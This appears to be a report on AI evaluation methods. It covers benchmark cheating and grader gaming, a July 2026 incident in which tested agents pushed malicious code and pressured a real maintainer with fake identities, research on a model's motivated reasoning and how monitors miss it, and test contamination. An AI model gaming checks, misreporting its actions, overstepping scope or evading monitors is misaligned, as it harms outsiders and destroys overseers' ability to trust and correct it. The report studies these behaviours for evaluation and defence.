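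Results also depend on how evaluators word the categories. The revised refusal scanner counts an agent as refusing if it abandons a task and claims that nobody can solve it, even if that claim is true. On the international exercise's task with the unreachable website, an agent that honestly reported the problem and stopped would have counted as refusing. Transect can replace category names with neutral codes, so evaluators can check whether a reviewing model is responding to a category's name instead of its definition.

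Reviewing very long transcripts is expensive even with AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident in which agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still doubted whether the results were reliable.

An agent's account of what it did can be wrong too. When the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested agents for data leaks, reviewers found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did (Singapore AISI, 2026). The reviewers also found gaps in how AI graders had interpreted the transcripts. Recorded tool calls and their outputs are therefore better evidence of what happened than an agent's commentary.

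Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent failed. B4's transcripts show that it refused, but not whether it could have solved the tasks. To find out, AISI would have needed to test a version without safeguards on the same tasks, or use a prompt that B4 did not refuse, and compare the scores.

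## Cheating and out-of-scope actions by tested agents

Transcripts can also show that a success was false. An agent with a command line and an internet connection has many ways to obtain a correct flag, some of which skip the work the task was designed to test. In December 2025, CAISI published what it found when it searched its old transcripts for such cases. AISI followed in July 2026 with an analysis of five models. A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people on the live internet.

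### Two kinds of false success

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's review, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They divide it into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. For example, a coding agent may change a program so that it passes the tests but still contains the fault.

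This definition depends on what the evaluators intended, so an agent can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI did not try to work out whether a model understood that its solution was unwelcome. Whether or not it did, the score no longer measures the intended skill. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can score lower than an equally skilled one that does not.

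Solution contamination occurs when a model looks up a benchmark's answers during the test. Unlike training data contamination, it can affect a model that has never seen the benchmark. According to CAISI, models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

### Searching old transcripts

CAISI gave its old transcripts to a panel of three AI reviewers, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each suspected case, the reviewer gave a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10, and could also mark whether cheating had led directly to a success.

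CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5. For example, scores of 9, 5 and 2 (average 5.3) would count, but scores of 10, 2 and 2 (average 4.7) would not.

The reviewers needed a lot of context. They struggled to tell whether an agent had solved the task without seeing its original score. When they weren't given the intended solution, they also marked legitimate answers to hacking tasks as possible cheating, because task authors hide flags in many ways. CAISI started with oversensitive reviewers and had people check the suspected cases, which made it less likely to miss a whole type of cheating. Cases where the reviewers disagreed helped the team find unclear rules.

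People checked every case of successful cheating CAISI reported. This guards against false alarms but doesn't find cases the reviewers missed, so the rates in the table are lower bounds. SWE-bench Verified is the checked version of SWE-bench, and CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of trials solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
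| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the software they had to fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These averages combine models with different rates. On Cybench, CAISI found three instances for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. On SWE-bench Verified, each of five models attempted 498 tasks once. o3 solved two after reading newer code, and o4-mini passed five by disabling checks or adding code that was unlikely to work outside the tests. o4-mini's five cases are 0.2% of all 2,490 trials but 1% of its 498.

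The effect of GPT-5's three cases on its Cybench score depends on the number of trials and how the score is calculated. With one trial on each of the 40 tasks, they would have added 7.5 percentage points. With ten trials per task, they would have added less than one point to the average success rate, but could have added 7.5 points to the share of tasks solved at least once if they were on three different tasks that GPT-5 never solved without cheating.

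Cheating was more common on CVE-Bench because some of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. The scorer checked whether the agent had caused a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, but not how the agent had caused it. Even GPT-4o, the oldest model to cheat this way, overloaded a server instead of using the vulnerability. If agents had succeeded in 30% of trials overall, a cheating rate of 4.8% would mean about one in six successes came from cheating.

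Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In one comparison of 14 models, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their trials, but no guess was right. Agents also edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. The low rates of successful cheating therefore mainly reflect how hard these tasks were to cheat on, and a more capable model might succeed.

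### Closing the loopholes

Internet access allowed the solution contamination on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Agents mostly used it to install software, and on hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and a mathematical database. Given these uses, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out a policy of running coding tests offline and limiting hacking tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. Real attackers have no such limits, so some scores under this policy may understate what agents can do. CAISI plans to keep checking which sites agents try to reach.

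Evaluators can also remove material that gives away the answer. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it. Other measures include stopping agents from editing files used in scoring and adding tests that the agents cannot see. Code written only to pass the visible tests is likely to fail hidden tests that use different values.

Some of the cheating broke no rule that CAISI had stated. Its Cybench prompt did not forbid agents to look up walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict and banned all outside information, although CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability. It also warns agents that they will fail if they cause the required effect without exploiting that vulnerability. Clearer rules also reduced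 false alarms from the AI reviewers.

CAISI recommends enforcing these rules because otherwise a model can raise its score by ignoring them. Evaluators can find and discard the affected trials if violations are rare, or use an AI grader to automatically mark those trials as failures if violations are common.

Evaluators also need to know the conditions others used when running the same benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other groups ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from the other groups' published transcripts.

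### One model, three time horizons

Discarding a trial and counting it as a failure can lead to very different results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, for instance, the agent extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

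| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about 18 months of progress.

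To see how the scoring rule can have such a large effect, suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at day-long tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in eight and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluators discard those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than a day under the first two rules and longer than a day under the third.

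Counting cheating as failure measures how often an agent completes tasks within the rules, but it can understate the agent's skill, because an agent that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the work. Counting cheating as success rewards skill at finding loopholes, which may have little to do with the task. As with the broken decompiler, discarding the trials is misleading if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

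METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty left after choosing a rule. Both of the higher estimates lie outside the standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the choice of rule mattered more than the statistical uncertainty METR would normally have reported.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores. This evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a past trend cannot show whether a new model departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

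Repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better estimate, provided that the agent did not find new ones.

### How often agents try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating differently, as taking an action that the rules forbid, or that is outside the task's scope, to reach a goal by an unintended route. AISI does not take this to imply an intention to deceive. It counted attempts, whereas CAISI's main table counts only trials that agents solved by cheating, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. For example, a failed attempt to break into the computer running the test adds to AISI's rate but not to CAISI's.

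An AI monitor labelled transcripts from AISI's hacking tests. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, but all five did so in some trials. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Trials with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
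| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 trials. If the other models had about as many trials and all trials were independent, the difference between any two rates would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 6.3 points between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because an agent can exploit the same loophole in every trial of a task.

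Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some agents tried more than one method in a single trial.

#### Why the rates are lower bounds

AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. This test doesn't measure how well the monitor detects cheating that people overlook. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases, but that assumes few false alarms remain. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest trials, it would add almost 2 percentage points to each model's rate.

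AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and it knows of no case in which successful cheating inflated a score. This is consistent with the rates in the table, which include failed attempts and cheating that AISI caught. However, reviewers may have failed to recognise some cheating.

Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI suggests that some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding, which would be another reason to state rules clearly.

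The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they would cheat. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, produced none in 87% of cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other trials, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

#### Impossible tasks

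AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to training. CAISI describes an earlier study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

These findings may not conflict. Cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task, and a more capable model may be better at finding a way to do it. On an ordinary task, a more capable model can more often succeed without cheating. Five models from two developers are too few to establish a trend.

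A configuration error once made one of AISI's hacking exercises impossible to solve. The agent tried persistently to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The agent did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI acknowledges that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### The incident of July 2026

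Between 25 and 28 July, agents in another AISI test took actions that affected people outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 trials. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

Switching off the filters and giving agents internet access were both common practice. Without the filters, refusals are less likely to hide a model's skill. Internet access makes a test more realistic by giving an agent tools and information that a human attacker would have, but it also lets the agent act on other people's systems, which a sandbox built to protect the evaluators' own systems doesn't prevent. During the incident, agents could reach outsiders without breaking out of their sandboxes, and none tried to break out.

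AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten trials. Nine of those trials involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Trials | Trials with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to persuade other people, or their AI tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. In several cases, only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

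The trials were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally keep trials separate by starting each in a fresh sandbox, but these agents could share information through the internet. Nine of the 43 trials (21%) were affected, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one agent's actions may have led to another's. Any flag an agent obtained with such help would also be poor evidence of what it could do alone.

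The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they would behave better. They averaged about nine trials each, and nine trials without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 28%.

#### What AISI had overlooked

AISI attributes the actions mainly to the agents' persistence on a hard task. In some trials, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, much as in the earlier impossible exercise. But some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

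The prompt did not tell agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit their internet use. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. Almost eight months earlier, CAISI had recommended clear rules and restricted internet access, mainly to keep scores valid. These measures would probably also have reduced the risk to outsiders.

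AISI also had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Agents can also gain access that testers chose to restrict. Anthropic found four other incidents in hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the agents to the real internet.

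### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had good reason to believe this, the test's design would be largely to blame. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on 23 October 2026.

Like other long trials, the original one used context compaction. The researchers summarized the conversation up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

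With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit instruction therefore had a much greater effect than evidence about the target, but did not always work. The instruction might have worked better in the user's original prompt than in a summary. The experiment also shows that a model's answers about what is allowed are poor evidence of how it will act during a long task.

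Five of the six other models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, possibly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

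#### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue with the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, although human developers use such tools too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared.

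This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers decided which justifications were invalid, and they may have been less likely to notice a bad argument for the correct conclusion. They also lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to explain where the behaviour came from.

If they are right, a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning may accept the model's excuses. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. Models often did not consider the consequences at all. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the trials in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

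#### Results from 100 simulated scenarios

To find out whether the behaviour was more widespread, the researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a hacking task with a clearly stated target. An AI model simulated the environment. The table shows how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Trials with attempted delivery |
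|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These are not estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Every trial started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, which may have encouraged agents to look for other routes. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, so its rate might have been higher in longer trials.

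An agent's suspicions about the test can distort its attack rate in either direction. If it thinks that nothing is real, it may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of trials that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is particularly hard to interpret. But if an agent suspects that its alignment is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of trials, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models' low rates came from better alignment or from recognising the test.

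A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning. The other models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's zero rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, and a more capable model with similar tendencies might have overcome the obstacles.

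Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in one. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real. Evaluators should still report how often each model wrote that it might be in a simulation, since a rate of 32% means something different if the agent nearly always believed its tools were fake.

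### Changes to AISI's tests

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber security agency, supported the work.

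Under the new approach, evaluators have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also committed to checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should remove one cause of cheating. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model acts as expected.

Tighter controls may change the scores. A new model tested without some tools could look weaker than an older one that was free to download any tool it needed. Retesting the older model under the new conditions would make the comparison fair. Evaluators could also put copies of useful tools and documentation inside the sandbox, which would restore some realism without letting agents reach outsiders.

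Monitoring during a test also complicates scoring, because if the monitor stops an agent for going out of scope, evaluators can't know whether it would have gone on to solve the task properly. They then have to count the trial as a failure, discard it or run it again. That choice can change the score substantially, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Reporting the number of stopped trials and the score under each rule would let readers judge the effect.

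## Private test tasks, contamination and saturation

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up an answer during a test, but the model may already have learned the answer in training. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks private. But once every leading model can solve a task, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between those models, even if it is private.

### Leaked answers and solved tasks

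Contamination makes a model look better than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the tasks and can solve a share p of the rest, its score is

m + (1 − m)p.

A model that can solve 40% of such tasks unaided, and has memorised the answers to 40% of them, scores 64%. It would rank above a model that can solve 60% and has memorised nothing.

Saturation hides differences between models. Suppose one agent fails 1% of tasks of a certain kind and another fails 0.1%. On a 41-task test, even the weaker agent would score 40 or 41 about 94% of the time.

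FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows how fast a benchmark can saturate. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then AI models had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

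The revision explains little of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems in June and removed seven others. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to fail, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the old version, and adjusting the starting score for this would raise it to only about 8%.

Leaked answers cannot explain much of it either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the tier's original 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one. Even if all seven deleted problems came from the held-out group and the split otherwise stayed the same, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra solved at least 12 of them. In an earlier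 test, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

### AISI's hacking tests from 2023 to 2026

AISI's private hacking suite has 96 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Human experience required | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
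| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

The levels are approximate. In December 2025, UK AISI's Trends Report equated apprentice level with less than a year of experience.

The best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks in late 2023 and half the time two years later, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its expert-level trials, AISI reported. The expert trials used up to 50 million tokens, while AISI's long-run results on the two easier levels used 2.5 million, so these figures do not form a single trend.

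By May 2026, Mythos Preview could solve the suite's six longest tasks in every trial, even with the smaller budget. AISI acknowledged that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. The 2.5-million-token cap keeps the old tasks useful for longer, but scores then come to depend more on how efficiently a model uses tokens and less on whether it can do the task at all.

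AISI has mainly responded by building longer tests. Its first hacking evaluations, in 2023, were conversations with a chatbot. Capture-the-flag tasks came next, followed by cyber ranges such as The Last Ones. The Trends Report gave results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three but rarely the other two.

Models soon solved the ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. That range focuses on industrial control systems, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 trials.

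A range can remain useful for testing weaker models after a stronger model first completes it. In July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, which is close to saturation, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

AISI expects cyber ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It plans to add active monitoring, intrusion detection on individual machines, and a simulated response to the attack. Unlike lengthening the attack path alone, these additions would also make the test more realistic.

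Models can outperform people on a test without saturating it. On AISI's private biology questions, experts scored 38%, and by late 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than that, which works out to about 61%. The questions could therefore still distinguish better models from worse ones.

### Held-out tasks in CAISI's comparisons

CAISI has used private tasks to check developers' claims about Chinese models, though not in every assessment. When it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported results on eight capability benchmarks and described none as held out. The model scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

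CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 used nine tests, two of which were held out. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

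| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
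| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Whether DeepSeek or Opus 4.6 ranks higher depends on the test. DeepSeek was ahead on four of the seven benchmarks that were not held out, but 16 or 17 points behind on both of the held-out ones. In its own report, which used benchmarks it had chosen, DeepSeek put the model roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind.

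The results in the table are not enough to conclude that DeepSeek had trained on the public tests. DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI based on challenges from a university's online platform. All three models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, so saturation could have hidden a real gap there. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified both involve software and ranked the models in the same order, but rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, is a different task from fixing a fault. Kimi K2 Thinking had shown a similar mix of strong mathematics and weak hacking on tests that were not held out.

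The held-out tests also make up 30% of CAISI's overall rating, and DeepSeek could not inspect or rerun their tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning among these nine benchmarks, so it counts for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for a tenth.

AISI's private tests gave somewhat different results for the same model. On the 70 hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even then. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because they come from few ranges. Private tasks avoid contamination, but estimates of how far a model trails the frontier still depend on which tasks the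 evaluators wrote.

#### Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3 within a week of its release, using one public benchmark and one private range. The public benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches between triggering a flaw and running arbitrary code on the target.

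The leading American models scored highest on both tests, followed by Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. With 41 tasks, each score could have a standard error of up to 7 points, so this gap would be weak evidence by itself. But Kimi K3 also led on the other test, the range, where it averaged 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is much clearer. The American models reached the final stage of ExploitBench on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. If Kimi K3 had one attempt at each task, its true rate of reaching that stage on similar flaws could still be as high as 7%.

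CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for other models. Even the wider interval doesn't account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. The institutes said they used a narrow set of tests because of how the model was hosted. Its weights were not yet public, and AISI planned to run its private tasks once they were.

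### Data that developers cannot see

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it. The first three tasks are image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they have little to do with the dangerous abilities AISI and CAISI usually test.

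AITE has two kinds of participants, both voluntary. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task that uses it, and learn how well leading models perform that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret.

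The programme's road map, which NIST (2026) published three days before the announcement, describes four phases of growth. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. For now, NIST warns against assuming that a model would do equally well on new data or tasks.

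Keeping the data private prevents memorisation, but each published score still leaks a little information about it. A developer that submitted ten versions of a model and advertised the best would get a flattering result partly by luck, as a team does when it picks the best of ten agents on its tuning tasks. The road map sets no limit on submissions. Limiting them, or reserving part of the data for a final score, would reduce the problem.

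The arrangement also requires developers to trust NIST with their models. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on other organisations' data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the partners will develop ways to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

CAISI and OpenMined will build on OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or obtaining a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). A hospital could, for example, let evaluators measure a model's accuracy on patient records and release only the score. Dangerous-capability tests are harder because the developer wants to keep its weights private and the government wants to keep its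 tasks private, yet the model has to read the tasks to attempt them. The agreement covers research into such problems, and the findings are meant to inform voluntary standards.

### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check private tasks for errors, and even careful authors make mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. A government's private tasks may have fewer errors or more, but readers cannot tell. As of May, CAISI had published only a brief description of PortBench, though it promised a fuller account. Someone who suspects that an American agency's private tests favour American models cannot run them to find out.

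AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so it could not simply publish them once models had saturated them.

Private sets also tend to be small, because experts have to write and test every task. The 70-task subset contains eight expert tasks. If Mythos Preview's rate of 73% came from eight tasks, and the model nearly always either solved a task or failed it, the standard error for expert tasks in general would be about

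√(0.73 × 0.27 / 8) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points.

A private task also becomes less private whenever a closed model attempts it, because such models normally run on computers that the developer controls. The developer could then see the instructions and everything the agent did, including a worked solution if the agent succeeded. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware, so DeepSeek never received the PortBench tasks. If CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, OpenAI and Anthropic did receive them. The tasks would then be better protected from DeepSeek than from the American developers, which would matter if CAISI used the same tasks to test those developers' next models.

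Contracts can reduce this risk. OpenAI, for example, offers not to retain eligible customers' data, but evaluators still have to trust it to comply. They don't need such a promise for open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware. Evaluators can also compare a model's results on tasks they have used for years with its results on new tasks of the same difficulty. If it does much better on the old tasks, it may have learned from earlier tests.

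### Samples, paired sets and replacement

Publishing a few examples lets outsiders judge a test's style and difficulty without exposing the rest. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, along with logs of models' attempts at them. AISI has published the software framework it uses to build hacking tasks. Neither release would reveal a wrong answer in a private task, so an independent reviewer with access to the full set would also help.

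Comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks of the same kind can reveal contamination. Suppose a new model scores 80% on 100 public tasks and 60% on 100 private ones. The private tasks may just be harder, so the evaluators also test an older model that was trained before the public tasks appeared. It scores 50% and 45%. The new model's score drops by 20 points and the older model's by 5, and the 15-point difference suggests that the new model had seen some of the public answers. But if the four scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9.5 points, so even these 200 tasks would provide only suggestive evidence.

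Evaluators can also replace old tasks with new ones that no existing model can have learned. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench because it was concerned that models had been exposed to old software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version built from flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

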